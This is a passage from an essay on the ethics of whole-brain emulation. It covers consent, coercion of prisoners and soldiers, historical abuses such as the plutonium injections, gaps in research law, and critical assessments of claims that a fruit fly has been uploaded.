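| Editing | Which repairs the team may make, and which changes to memory, mood or values it may never make |
| Reading | Who may decode the volunteer's memories, including those that involve other people |
| Pausing | Who may stop a copy, for how long, and what would oblige them to restart it |
| Deletion | Who may delete a copy or the scan, and what happens to a copy too damaged to say what it wants |
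| Withdrawal | How the volunteer can pull out before death, who can do so for them afterwards, and how a copy can refuse |

A new copy will probably need some editing, but it may be unable to consent until the editing is done. In Hayworth's story, specialists spend three weeks adjusting the man's emulation until roses look the right colour and vanilla ice cream no longer tastes sour. They can also tell when he is lying about how something feels. The volunteer could authorise repairs in advance and set a target for them, such as the character and abilities that friends and earlier tests had recorded. Without a fixed target, the people making repairs could end up making the copy more obedient.

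Withdrawing consent gets harder at each stage. The volunteer can walk away before the procedure. Once the volunteer has died, only someone they had appointed could stop the scan. After the scan, the data can be copied. The Human Genome Project could not let donors withdraw their sequences from its public database. Outsiders would find it hard to check a promise to destroy every copy of a brain scan, particularly one made by a secret national programme.

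The agreement should also limit the programme without binding the copy. A volunteer can forbid the programme from running more than one copy, but cannot commit that copy to ten years of work. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation would be legally responsible for a contract it had no part in signing. If the copy is a new person, it clearly should not be. If it is the volunteer, it still faces a life that the volunteer could not have understood when signing, and few legal systems would force a person to carry out even an ordinary contract for personal labour. An instruction to delete the copy after a year fails for the same reason if the copy wants to live.

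### What people already agree to

Present-day brain mapping requires far less sacrifice than a whole-brain scan would. In 2024, researchers mapped a cubic millimetre of cortex from a woman with epilepsy. Surgeons had removed the tissue to reach the part of her brain that they were treating. The operation was for her benefit, she did not die for the map, and the sample was too small to emulate a person. Her case resembles a whole-brain scan in one respect, since the images are online and she could not withdraw them if she later changed her mind.

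Hayworth, who co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, proposed in 2018 that hospitals develop brain preservation as an option for terminal patients. Under anaesthetic, a patient would receive glutaraldehyde, a fixative that kills almost instantly while locking the brain's proteins in place. Doctors would then add antifreeze chemicals and store the body at −130°C, in the hope that someone would later scan the brain and emulate it. An independent organisation would check small samples of the brain and report the results to the hospital, the family, the regulator and the insurer. These checks can show whether the brain's structure has survived, but not whether anyone will ever revive the patient.

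Hayworth treats survival through emulation as a matter of personal opinion and argues that only scientific evidence that revival is impossible, not other people's doubts, would justify denying the procedure to a patient who wants it. This is a strong argument for letting dying people choose, but if survival is a matter of opinion, a recruiter has no right to promise it. Hayworth's story includes people whose contracts allow descendants to consult their decoded memories but forbid anyone to create a conscious emulation. Agreeing to preservation and agreeing to be run as an emulation are separate decisions, and the fixed brain can be stored between them.

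The company Nectome has tried to sell something similar, and its early history shows how easily the information condition can fail. According to Startups Magazine, in 2018 it planned to pump embalming chemicals into terminally ill people while they were alive and under general anaesthetic, and expected California's assisted-dying law to cover this. A co-founder called the product "100% fatal". Nectome had taken more than $200,000 in deposits, according to *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018).

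The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a subcontract with Nectome under a federal grant for work that the MIT Media Lab described as basic research on mouse brain circuits. In April 2018 MIT announced that it would end the arrangement, citing the scientific premises of Nectome's commercial plans and some of the company's public statements (Quartz, *MIT will terminate its contract with Nectome*). The co-founder then told Live Science that Nectome had no plans to embalm a living person or animal, and a reference to backing up minds disappeared from its website. These changes gave anyone who had paid a deposit because of the earlier wording reason to question what they had bought.

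Nectome spent the years up to 2025 adapting its laboratory method to real deaths, and began advance sales in 2026. In *Less Dead*, its co-founder Aurelia Song (2026) explains that preservation now takes place after legal death but must begin within twelve minutes. Clients must therefore be terminally ill, travel to Oregon and use medical aid in dying, in which a doctor prescribes lethal drugs that the patient takes. Oregon requires two doctors to agree that the patient has less than six months to live, and patients must normally wait fifteen days after their first request. Someone with early Alzheimer's disease, like the man in Hayworth's story, would usually have too long left to live to qualify.

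Some of the company's questions to clients would belong in any agreement to be emulated. Clients may forbid destructive uploading, allow it only after a hundred years, or allow it only once a thousand other people have tried it and liked it. They also say whether they want to be cremated if the company is about to lose custody of their body. *Nectome: All That I Know* (2026), a customer's account of a visit in March, adds that interviewers check whether clients understand the risks and can consent, and ask them which countries their remains must never enter. The questions in the two accounts cover whether and when to revive someone, but not how many copies may be made, what work a copy might do or whether its mind may be edited.

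Song writes that, according to current theories of neuroscience, the method preserves enough to restore a person. But of the 21 practitioners who told McKenzie and colleagues which measurements would convince them that a brain's memories had survived, 17 accepted traceable wiring and four said that no indirect measurement would be enough. Nectome had not yet preserved a client at the time of the visit. Its tests used young, healthy pigs that had not taken the slow-acting drugs an Oregon patient swallows. The customer thought it 75 per cent likely that many early clients would lose significant parts of their brains while the team gained experience, but bought two discounted places anyway.

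The agreement may also take a legal form that the client doesn't expect. Nectome's clients would need to donate their brain and body for scientific research, Borys Wróbel of the company told New Scientist in an article that Prisco (2026) reposted as *Huge leap for brain preservation*. Other providers accept consent from relatives. Sparks Brain Preservation's *Services* page offers one set of forms to people who sign up themselves and another to next of kin. A relative's signature may be good enough for storage, since the family can still choose cremation later, but it is a poor basis for waking someone up.

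### A dying patient in a hurried programme

Suppose a woman of 58 has terminal cancer and about five months to live. A programme that believes its rival is close offers to make her the first person scanned. She understands the offer, and nobody threatens her. She accepts because it is the only chance of survival anyone has offered her.

Hope does not invalidate a dying volunteer's consent. Patients also join trials of new cancer drugs out of hope, and a rule against offering hope to the dying would take away choices that many of them want. But she may mistake a research project for a treatment, an error that research ethicists call the therapeutic misconception. A doctor who offers a risky operation is trying to save her, whereas the programme's researchers need a brain and may learn what they want to know even if she never wakes up in any form.

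She could also have her brain preserved and wait for a better scan, an option the programme may not mention. Suppose the first scan has a 30 per cent chance of producing a sound copy, and that the chance would rise to 80 per cent once the method had matured. Waiting would give her better odds if her stored brain had more than a 37.5 per cent chance of lasting until then and reaching someone willing to scan it. Her view of personal identity doesn't affect the comparison, because any doubt that the copy would be her reduces the value of both options equally. The percentages are only illustrative, but the first scan is likely to be among the worst ever made, and she can be scanned only once.

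The programme might reply that storage companies can fail, and that a copy made this year would wake among people she knows. These are reasonable grounds for choosing the scan if she has weighed them, but they would not excuse a programme that hid the option of storage or relied on her being unable to afford it. Nectome's full price in 2026 was $250,000, and Sparks charges $45,000 for standard brain preservation. Both sums are tiny compared with the cost of a human scan, so a programme could promise to pay for her storage if she declined the scan. If she still chose the scan, her choice would be much better evidence of what she wanted.

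The woman's symptoms could pressure her to consent as much as her hopes could. In 2019 Genetic Literacy Project's *Terminally ill California man is first to undergo cryonic preservation* reported the case of Norman Hardy, whose prostate cancer had spread to his bones and lungs. According to his cryonics provider, Hardy chose an assisted death because his "pain had been poorly managed". To let the woman decide freely, a programme would first make sure that she had good pain relief from doctors who did not work for it.

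The timing of her death would create another conflict. The team would want her brain before the illness or its treatment damaged it, and preferably before her heart stopped, because laboratories get their best results with animals that way. She might want to see her daughter's wedding in three months. A schedule that depended on her dying in week six would put pressure on her even if everybody was kind about it. The programme could reduce the pressure by preparing several candidates and letting each one set the date or withdraw without giving a reason.

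### Whom to scan first

Feygin and colleagues would choose the first person to be scanned through a long public competition. They propose advertising worldwide to adults between 21 and 65, screening applicants with deliberately tedious tests of personality and values, and then having a small group live with the researchers for as long as the budget allows. The stay would give candidates time to understand what they were agreeing to and to change their minds. The researchers favour people who are compassionate, content with their lives and not very interested in power. They would exclude anyone with a serious brain injury, dementia, certain psychiatric diagnoses or a conviction for violence.

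Most of these criteria protect the public from a dangerous copy, and they conflict with the volunteer's interests. A healthy, contented 35-year-old would probably give the best scan and the most stable copy, but would lose the most by dying. A patient with weeks to live would lose far less, but may be over 65 or have a brain tumour. Feygin and colleagues can partly avoid this conflict because they assume that the volunteer may survive the scan, and they plan lifelong support for that person. If the scan is fatal, the fairest candidate is probably someone who already qualifies for an assisted death, whose disease has spared the brain, and who would accept the offer even if the copy turned out to be a different person.

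They also suggest that the first person should know AI research well, and that it might be safest to upload a team of AI safety researchers together so that the copies could check one another. The copies would also have company. But very few such experts are dying, and the rule against using the programme's own staff would exclude some of them. Scanning a whole team at once would also put more people at risk from a flaw in the method. If the flaw ruined the first scans, five people would have died when the programme could have found the problem by scanning one.

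## Coerced subjects and gaps in legal protection

A state in a hurry might choose its first scan subject from people it can already reach instead of holding a public competition. It has power over prisoners, soldiers and the programme's own staff, and its hospitals give it access to dying patients and the recently dead. Some of these people could not easily refuse a scan, and the dead could not refuse.

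### Coercion, inducement and use without consent

Coercion means getting someone's agreement by threatening to leave them worse off than they would otherwise be, or than they have a right to be. Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that the person stops weighing the risks properly. Use without consent means that nobody asks the person, or that the team lies about what it is doing.

A prisoner could face coercion, undue inducement and use without consent. A warden who threatens solitary confinement for refusing a scan is coercing the prisoner. A promise to pay off the family's debts could be an undue inducement. The US research rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) require reviewers of prison studies to check whether the advantages on offer would impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks in a setting that allows little choice. If guards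 take the prisoner to hospital for a "check-up" that is really the scan, the prisoner is being used without consent.

A prisoner on death row is a harder case if the state offers him a scan in place of a lethal injection. He will die either way, and only the scan gives him any chance of waking up, so the offer seems to add to his choices. But a state that wants brains can pass more death sentences or reject more appeals, and he cannot tell whether this motive affected his case. *At what price?* (Cooper, 2020) quotes John Chisholm, then chair of the British Medical Association's medical ethics committee, who argued that the threat of execution rules out informed consent to organ donation. Applied to scanning, this argument would deny the prisoner the one option that might help him. A state concerned about his interests could commute his sentence before offering the scan.

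Ordering a soldier to undergo a scan would be coercion, because disobedience brings punishment. A commander's polite request can carry nearly the same pressure. Soldiers accept deadly risks when they enlist, but most missions offer a good chance of coming home, and nobody enlists to have copies of their mind put to work indefinitely. Employees of the programme would face milder threats, to their careers and friendships, but if the programme were secret, they could not ask an outsider for advice.

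Offering a scan to a dying patient is not coercion, because the programme did not cause the illness. Doctors would be coercing the patient if they withheld pain relief until the patient agreed. Scanning dying patients without their consent may be the greater danger, since their deaths would surprise nobody. Nobody can threaten or tempt the recently dead, but a programme could take their brains without permission or offer money to their grieving families.

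### The plutonium injections

In August 1944 a vial of plutonium burst in the face of Don Mastick, a chemist at the Los Alamos laboratory, and some entered his mouth. The laboratory's health director had no way to tell how much remained in his body. By March 1945 urine samples suggested that other workers might be near or above the safety limit. The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, decided to inject hospital patients with known doses and measure how much they excreted. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) investigated these injections for the US government and reported in 1995.

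Between 1945 and 1947, doctors injected eighteen patients with plutonium: eleven at Rochester, three at Chicago, three in California and one at Oak Ridge. None of them stood to benefit. A Chicago investigator recalled telling patients that the substance was not necessarily for their benefit but might help others, which ACHRE considered misleading because it implied some chance of benefit. All the available evidence suggested that the Rochester patients knew nothing about the experiment. A physician who claimed to have injected the Oak Ridge patient said nobody had obtained the patient's consent. In 1974, officials examined sixteen of the patients' charts and found a record of consent in only one, which belonged to the only patient injected after an April 1947 directive required written evidence of consent.

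The doctors expected no immediate illness from such small doses, and they tried to limit the danger of cancer ten or twenty years later by choosing patients who were likely to die sooner. Some of those patients had been misdiagnosed, and a few lived for more than twenty years. ACHRE could not establish whether the plutonium had physically harmed anyone, and it accepted that the results still help to protect nuclear workers. It nevertheless judged the experiments unethical because the doctors had deceived patients and used them as mere means, and it said that dying people are owed as much respect as anyone else.

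Secrecy made proper consent harder to obtain. Mark Goodman, writing for the American Physical Society, points out that nobody could tell the patients what the experiment involved while plutonium was secret. ACHRE accepted that security might have justified hiding the name of a substance, but not hiding that it wasn't a treatment. After the war, officials kept the reports classified mainly to avoid what one of them called a "devastating lawsuit". ACHRE found that the new consent rules gave officials another reason for secrecy, because they could release only reports of experiments that had met those rules. A brain emulation programme that adopted good rules late might likewise hide the scans it had made before adopting them.

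The Manhattan Project probably gained very little by not asking for consent. ACHRE saw no reason to think that people would have been unwilling to volunteer, and some had written to the Atomic Energy Commission, the project's successor, to offer themselves for radiation research. Unlike a fatal brain scan, the injections left the patients alive and feeling no worse, so doctors willing to give a tracer dose might still refuse to kill. They might find it easier to scan a patient who was about to die anyway, and such a death would also be easier to conceal.

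### An executed man's body

In 1991 the US National Library of Medicine hired anatomists at the University of Colorado to make a digital atlas of the human body. They wanted someone aged 21 to 60 who had died without serious injury or infection, and at first finding suitable bodies was the slowest part of the work. They found Joseph Paul Jernigan on death row in Texas, as Hildebrandt, Champney and Cornwall recount in *The Visible Human Project*. The state executed him for murder on 5 August 1993, and his body reached the anatomists within eight hours. They froze it, cut it into 1,871 slices a millimetre thick, photographed the slices and put the images online, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dead Killer Becomes Online Body of Knowledge*.

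Jernigan had signed the state's donation form, perhaps to spare his family the cost of a burial. An official at the library called the arrangement "extremely convenient". The anatomists did not cause his death, and he had given clearer consent than most of the plutonium patients. But a man awaiting execution has few other ways to help his family, and consent to donate a body to science falls far short of the consent needed to copy a person.

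The project also lost control of its data. It meant to keep Jernigan anonymous, but reporters identified him from the published details of his death. Companies now build anatomy software from the free images, usually without telling users where the images came from. If a programme released a brain scan in the same way, anyone with enough computers could run an emulation of that person.

Nobody could have emulated Jernigan from these images, because the slices were tens of thousands of times too thick to show his synapses. Eight hours is also too long to leave a brain unpreserved; Nectome aims to start preservation within twelve minutes of death. To scan an executed prisoner's brain for emulation, a programme would have to station its team at the execution or use the fixative to kill the prisoner.

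### Executed prisoners' organs in China

Transplant surgeons also have to work quickly after death, and some in China may have removed organs before the donor had died. BioEdge's *Chinese doctors have participated in organ donation executions of prisoners* (2025) reports that Matthew Robertson, an Australian researcher, and Jacob Lavee, an Israeli transplant surgeon, examined 2,838 Chinese transplant papers published between 1980 and 2015. In 71 of them, they found evidence that doctors had not properly declared brain death before removing organs. If so, the surgery may have killed the donors.

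China has admitted that executed prisoners were the main source of organs for tens of thousands of transplants from the 1980s until early this century. It says that voluntary donation has been the only legal source since 2015, and *A Decade of Lung Transplantation in China (2015–2024)* states the same position. *Historical development and current status of organ procurement from death-row prisoners* (2015) reports that China announced the change without any new law or regulation. New transplant regulations took effect in May 2024, but *A scoping review of the present condition of organ donation* reports that the legal definition of brain death remains unclear.

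Outside experts disagree about whether the practice ended. In 2019 Robertson, Lavee and the statistician Raymond Hinde argued that China had fabricated its figures, because they followed a quadratic equation almost exactly. Cooper reports two opposing reviews. David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician, called the method appropriate and the fit remarkable, but could not say what had caused it. Jack Kalbfleisch of the University of Michigan found the official data plausible and a bold scheme of manipulation less so.

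Spiegelhalter had reviewed the work for an unofficial tribunal set up by a campaign group, the International Coalition to End Transplant Abuse in China (ETAC). The tribunal concluded in 2019 that China was still killing prisoners of conscience for their organs, and that followers of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong were probably the main victims. It accepted an estimate of 60,000 to 90,000 transplants a year, whereas China reported 20,201 patients in 2018. Francis Delmonico, who chaired the World Health Organization's transplant taskforce, rejected that range as unrealistic for one country. Cooper's investigation found no hard evidence that the worst practices had continued.

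More recent reports add to the doubts about oversight. Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *Red flags of China's organ transplant abuse*, describe an ETAC study that found that the Communist Party controls the bodies meant to supervise transplants independently. Tatlow discloses having testified to the tribunal. ETAC's *Red Flags Part 2* (2026) reports that doctors named in Robertson and Lavee's study are still active. The evidence against the official figures is stronger than the evidence for any particular number of victims. Only an independent inspection could show what happens now.

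China's admissions alone show that a state can supply hospitals with the bodies of executed prisoners for decades and find doctors to use them. They are not evidence that China plans to scan anyone, but a scanning programme would be much harder to detect. It might need only a dozen brains, while thousands of transplants a year produce patients, waiting times and published papers that outsiders can study.

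### What the law covers

The Nuremberg Code is a set of ten principles that American judges issued in 1947 at the end of a trial of Nazi doctors. It requires voluntary consent. Even with consent, it rules out experiments that researchers expect to kill the subject, except perhaps when the doctors running the experiment are also subjects. Read literally, it forbids a destructive scan of any living volunteer except possibly the programme's own doctors, whom Feygin and colleagues would bar. But the Code is not a treaty, and it works mostly through national rules that drew on it.

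The main US rules, known as the Common Rule, cover research that federal agencies conduct, fund or regulate, including work by the Pentagon and the CIA. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a human subject as "a living individual". A team that pumps fixative into someone's brain before legal death is therefore experimenting on a human subject, but may not be if it starts a minute after death. The Food and Drug Administration's separate rules only imply that a subject must be alive, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison IRB, a research ethics board.

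Under the Common Rule, a dying woman whom researchers interview about her childhood is a subject during the interviews, but loses that status when she dies, just before they scan her brain. Her memories would contain private information about living people. CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics, notes that a study of a dead person's records or tissue may make living relatives subjects. Her husband could therefore have more protection under the rule than she does.

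Body-donation law fills part of the gap. US states have versions of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which lets adults leave their bodies to research and generally lets relatives decide when someone dies without having chosen. The act covers who may give a body and for what broad purpose, so a gift "for research" might permit a brain scan even if no one had discussed running a copy of the brain.

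Some universities add their own review of research on the dead, but a secret national programme would have no duty to do the same. The University of Pittsburgh set up a committee for such research after the surgeon Thomas Starzl and colleagues proposed transplanting animal organs into brain-dead people, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The allure and dangers of experimenting with brain dead bodies*. *Bioengineered Organ Research on the Recently Deceased* recommends this committee as a model and mentions reported cases of people using fresh bodies without permission.

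Soldiers have stronger formal protection. The U.S. Code's *Limitation On Use Of Humans As Experimental Subjects* bars the use of defence funds for experiments on people without their advance informed consent. The defence secretary may waive this only if the research would help develop a medical product that the armed forces need and may directly benefit the subject. A programme could claim that scanning a mortally wounded soldier's brain offers the soldier a chance of survival, so the waiver might depend on whether an emulation would be the same person.

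The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3216.02 Requirements* also prohibits superiors from attending the consent process or influencing subordinates to take part in research. Duke University Health System IRB's *Research Supported by a Department of Defense (DoD) Component* (2026) confirms that the underlying instruction still applies. But another part of the U.S. Code allows the president to waive soldiers' consent to unapproved drugs during a military operation. Congress has therefore already accepted military need as a reason to override consent, though this waiver would not authorise a scan.

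The federal health department may support research on prisoners in only four categories, including low-risk studies of prison life and treatments likely to improve the subject's health. A fatal scan of a healthy prisoner would fit none of these, but the limits bind other departments only if those departments have adopted them. The head of any department may also waive the Common Rule for particular research if the alternative procedures are consistent with the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics. The department must normally publish the waiver and its reasons, although an executive order could remove that requirement.

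The newest international instrument, UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, has less force. The member states of the UN's education, science and culture agency adopted it in November 2025. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that protects freedom of thought and people's control over their minds and bodies. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, it calls for free and informed consent and includes a right to refuse neurotechnology. Scanning a prisoner by force would clearly violate these principles, but the prisoner could not enforce them in court. They also barely cover a brain scanned after death or a copy of a brain.

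### Subject, data or property

A copy would qualify as a research subject under the Common Rule only if it were a living individual, and the rule does not define "living". Officials under pressure would probably take the word to mean biological life. In that case, the programme could experiment on the copy without ethics review.

If the law treated the copy as data, the data would be about a dead person. The European Union's data protection regulation does not cover the dead, though member states may add their own rules. US health privacy law protects medical records for fifty years after death, but only when healthcare providers, insurers or their contractors hold them. Even a strict privacy law that could stop the programme from publishing the copy's memories would not stop it from running the copy in pain.

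Without a new law, the copy would probably be property at first, because it would consist of files on the programme's computers. Taking it would be theft, not kidnapping, and the owner could lend or delete it. A state would probably also classify the files, so a copy that wrote to a lawyer about its treatment might be leaking secrets.

A programme could also describe the volunteer as dead to escape the rules on human subjects, then describe the copy as the same person to rely on the volunteer's signature. These claims are inconsistent, because the signature is the copy's own only if the volunteer has survived, and a surviving subject may withdraw. A legislature could close this gap without settling what makes someone the same person. It could extend the definition of a human subject to anyone whose brain a team preserves or scans for emulation, before or after legal death, and to every copy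 run from the scan. That would require consent and independent review without deciding whether copies should vote or own property.

### Whether coercion defeats itself

A programme might avoid coercion out of self-interest, because a coerced person's copy might refuse to work or only pretend to cooperate. A guard can see whether a prisoner has dug a ditch, but not whether a copied physicist is really stuck on a problem. Some people already pay to have their brains preserved, so willing subjects are available, and a programme that needed good work would seem to do better by recruiting them.

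The programme could still get round a copy's refusal. It could scan several people and run only the most compliant copies, or keep restarting one copy from a saved state and trying new approaches. If each approach had a 5 per cent chance of persuading the copy, fifty attempts would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. At 20,000 to 80,000 dollars an hour for computing, fifty one-hour attempts would cost 1 to 4 million dollars, which is very little for a programme that had spent billions. This calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of working, so it would not apply to a copy that was determined to refuse every time.

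If persuasion failed, deception might work. The programme could tell a prisoner's copy that a court had freed him and that he was recovering in hospital. Such lies are best suited to short tasks. A copy advising on strategy would need accurate information about the world for months, which would give it time to notice inconsistencies in the story. Restarting the copy would erase its memory of the discovery, but also its work.

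The self-interest argument also assumes that the programme needs cooperation. The plutonium patients produced useful data without knowing they were in an experiment. Engineers could use an unwilling copy to test whether an emulated visual system responded to a face, and the first copies might be too damaged to cooperate anyway. A programme would therefore have good reason to seek consent from the scientist whose judgement it wanted, but much less reason to seek it from the people whose brains it used earlier to get the method working.

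## How to tell whether an emulation is faithful

Engineers would have to check whether their model works like the brain it emulates. If they adjust the model until it matches an hour of recordings, the match shows only that they adjusted it well. To test whether the model has captured how the brain works, they would need to validate it against measurements they had held back, such as a second hour of recordings that they never looked at.

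Convincing behaviour is weak evidence of fidelity because many different mechanisms can produce it. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* contrasts validating an emulation with judging ordinary AI. A program built to solve a maze succeeds if it gets through, whatever happens inside it, but an emulation of a mouse has to take the same wrong turns the mouse would take, with the same neurons firing.

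### The fly that Eon Systems announced

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released videos of a virtual fruit fly that walked towards slices of banana, stopped to clean dust off its antennae and then ate. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called it "a real uploaded animal". The claim reached millions of people. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post that followed two days later, describes a loop of four steps:

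1. Something happens in the virtual world. A leg touches sugar, for example, or dust lands on an antenna, and the software activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds. It contains about 140,000 simplified neurons, and each one adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses the charge, and fires if the total crosses a threshold.
3. The software reads a few output neurons that the team picked by hand. Two of them set the direction of travel and another type sets the forward speed. Others trigger grooming or feeding.
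4. Controllers in a ready-made model of a fly's body turn these commands into joint movements for the next 15 milliseconds. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

A living fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, where other circuits turn them into coordinated steps. Eon's model had no nerve cord. Its walking controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model only had to supply a speed and a direction. Eon compares the neurons it chose to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let an observer predict the car's path without modelling the engine. That is a reasonable way to study steering, but the smooth walking in the video revealed little about the brain model, because the controllers would have walked smoothly even if the steering commands were random.

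Eon acknowledged most of the system's limits. The model left out hormones, hunger and learning, and its 15-millisecond step may be too slow for some behaviours. The team chose somewhat arbitrarily how strongly each output neuron affected the body. The fly's visual activity was "decorative", because it hardly influenced what the fly did. Eon also warned against treating the demonstration as proof that wiring alone could produce everything a fly does. Andregg had mentioned some of these limits in the announcement, including the fly's inability to form long-term memories, but still called the result an upload.

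### What the 91 per cent measures

Andregg also wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy", but neither the announcement nor the technical post explained the figure. It probably comes from earlier work on the brain model, before it had a body. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested 164 of the model's predictions about feeding and grooming circuits and found that 91 per cent agreed with experiments. Philip Shiu later became Eon's head of engineering. If this is the source, the figure measures how well the brain model alone predicted the effects of particular neurons, not how closely the fly in the video behaved like a real one.

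A single experiment tested most of the 164 predictions. The researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched whether each fly extended its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. Ten of the 11 types that the model predicted would cause this did so, as did four of the 95 that it predicted would not. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent, which may explain why a Human Progress account of the demonstration gives the bodiless model's accuracy as 95 per cent instead of 91.

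A high score was easy to get in this experiment, because only 14 of the 106 types had any effect. Someone who predicted no effect for every type would have been right about 92 of them, or 87 per cent. Excluding this experiment, Shiu and colleagues put the model's accuracy at 84 per cent.

The brain model nevertheless passed some demanding tests. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. The model also correctly predicted that a group of taste neurons thought to attract flies would suppress feeding. Sugar activated the main feeding neuron in every simulation with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 when the researchers randomly shuffled the connection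 strengths. These results are good evidence that the wiring carries information about feeding and grooming. Eon's demonstration gave the model a body, but Eon published no comparable test of the two together.

### Objections and Eon's reply

Several scientists told The Verge, in *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), that Eon had not supported its claim. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal wanted a report detailed enough for other laboratories to reproduce the work. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, wanted Eon to compare the virtual fly with real flies on clearly defined measures, and pointed out that "the fly does not fly". Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University objected that the model lacked neurotransmitters and connection strengths. His objection was partly unfair, since the model used a predicted transmitter for each neuron and counted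 synapses as a stand-in for strength, though nobody had measured the actual strengths.

Carboncopies Foundation argues that a body model that can already balance and walk hides the brain model's errors, because it turns even a noisy, badly timed signal into a normal step. A random number generator connected to the same controllers might also appear to behave like a fly. The virtual world made the task easier still, because there was only one sensible thing to do at each moment, such as grooming when there was dust or eating when there was food.

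The virtual fly was also not a copy of one individual fly. Its wiring came from one fly and its body shape from another, and its visual model was based on a template of fly visual circuits and trained to perform a task. If someone had taught the fly that supplied the wiring to avoid an odour before the scan, Eon's demonstration could not have shown whether the memory had survived.

When The Verge put the criticisms to Andregg, he stood by the claim but said that uploading came in "different levels". Fidelity does come in degrees, but a level means little until someone specifies which tests an emulation must pass to reach it. If the lowest level requires only measured wiring and some lifelike behaviour, the bodiless model of 2024 already nearly qualified. Eon said it was drafting a framework for specifying fidelity, which could define the levels. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises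 questions about connectome models*, Shiu agreed that the fly was not a full copy and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton, John Tuthill and colleagues at the University of Washington answered Eon with a deliberately absurd experiment. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), they connected a virtual fly's body to a model of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs. One network translated the fly's sensations into signals for the worm's neurons, and another translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. They trained the two networks, but not the worm model, using deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by rewards, until the body reproduced the movements of real walking flies.

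The fly walked realistically. A worm's brain cannot contain instructions for moving six legs, so the training must have supplied them. Realistic walking is no evidence that the brain model is correct, or even that it comes from the right species. The experiment did not copy Eon's method exactly, because Eon says it chose the links between brain and body by hand. The experiment doesn't show whether Eon's brain model did anything useful, but it does show that the walking is no reason to think so.

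The journal *eLife* published the paper unrevised, with three reviews. The reviewers welcomed the warning but criticised the experiment. One complained that the researchers had not tested their own suggestion that a randomly connected network would work as well as the worm's brain. They could also have shuffled the worm's wiring or replaced it with a simple mathematical oscillator. Without such controls, nobody can say whether the worm's wiring helped.

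The worm model may well have helped, because worms crawl by bending rhythmically. Two reviewers suggested that the model contained a real rhythm, which the training used to drive the legs. Walking may need very little from a brain beyond that rhythm, and The Transmitter has reported that a network of just three neurons in a fly's nerve cord can produce it. The third reviewer thought it would be harder to train a worm model to navigate by sight. This reviewer also asked how the researchers would have recognised a meaningless model if they had used a fly's brain and got everything else right, which the experiment gave them no way to do.

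### Flies with untrained wiring

Two studies from late 2026 tried to close this gap by leaving out the training. In October Minnick and colleagues built a network of 172,433 neurons from the map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, and kept the neuron settings Shiu's team had published. They connected it to a virtual body through fixed rules. Twenty simulated flies then searched nine arenas for 32 sources of odour, some behind walls.

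The flies reached 95 per cent of the sources on average. Flies with scrambled wiring, in which each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners, reached 18 per cent. The researchers also recorded the leg commands from successful runs, turned each fly 30 degrees at the start, and replayed the commands with the senses switched off. In these replays the flies reached only 2 per cent of the sources, so the original flies were not following a fixed path that happened to lead to food.

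This was a much better test than Eon's, but the fixed rules contributed more to the flies' success than it appears from these numbers. One rule compared the odour on the fly's left and right and turned the fly accordingly. The network influenced the turn only through a single number, the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge this, and they ran another test in a smaller arena with three sources. Flies with scrambled wiring reached an average of 0.1 sources. When the researchers held the balance at roughly its normal value, the same flies reached an average of 2.55.

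In November, Muñoz Arias rebuilt the whole system and tested this rule directly (*The cyborg fly*, 2026). The table gives the average number of sources a fly reached, out of 32.

| Condition | Minnick and colleagues | Muñoz Arias's rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.3 | 22.8 |
| Scrambled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Odour-learning centre disabled | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, odour rule switched off | not tested | 1.9 |
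| Real wiring, number fixed | not tested | 23.5 |
| Scrambled wiring, number fixed | not tested | 22.9 |
| Odour-learning centre disabled, number fixed | not tested | 24.8 |

Without the hand-written rule, a simulated fly with real wiring did no better than a random walk. With the rule on and the number fixed, scrambled and damaged brains did about as well as the intact one. These results suggest that the real wiring produced a suitable number, but the navigation came from the rule. One weakness of the rebuild is that it fell short of the original score by more than Muñoz Arias had allowed in advance, but its main result agrees with the smaller test by Minnick and colleagues.

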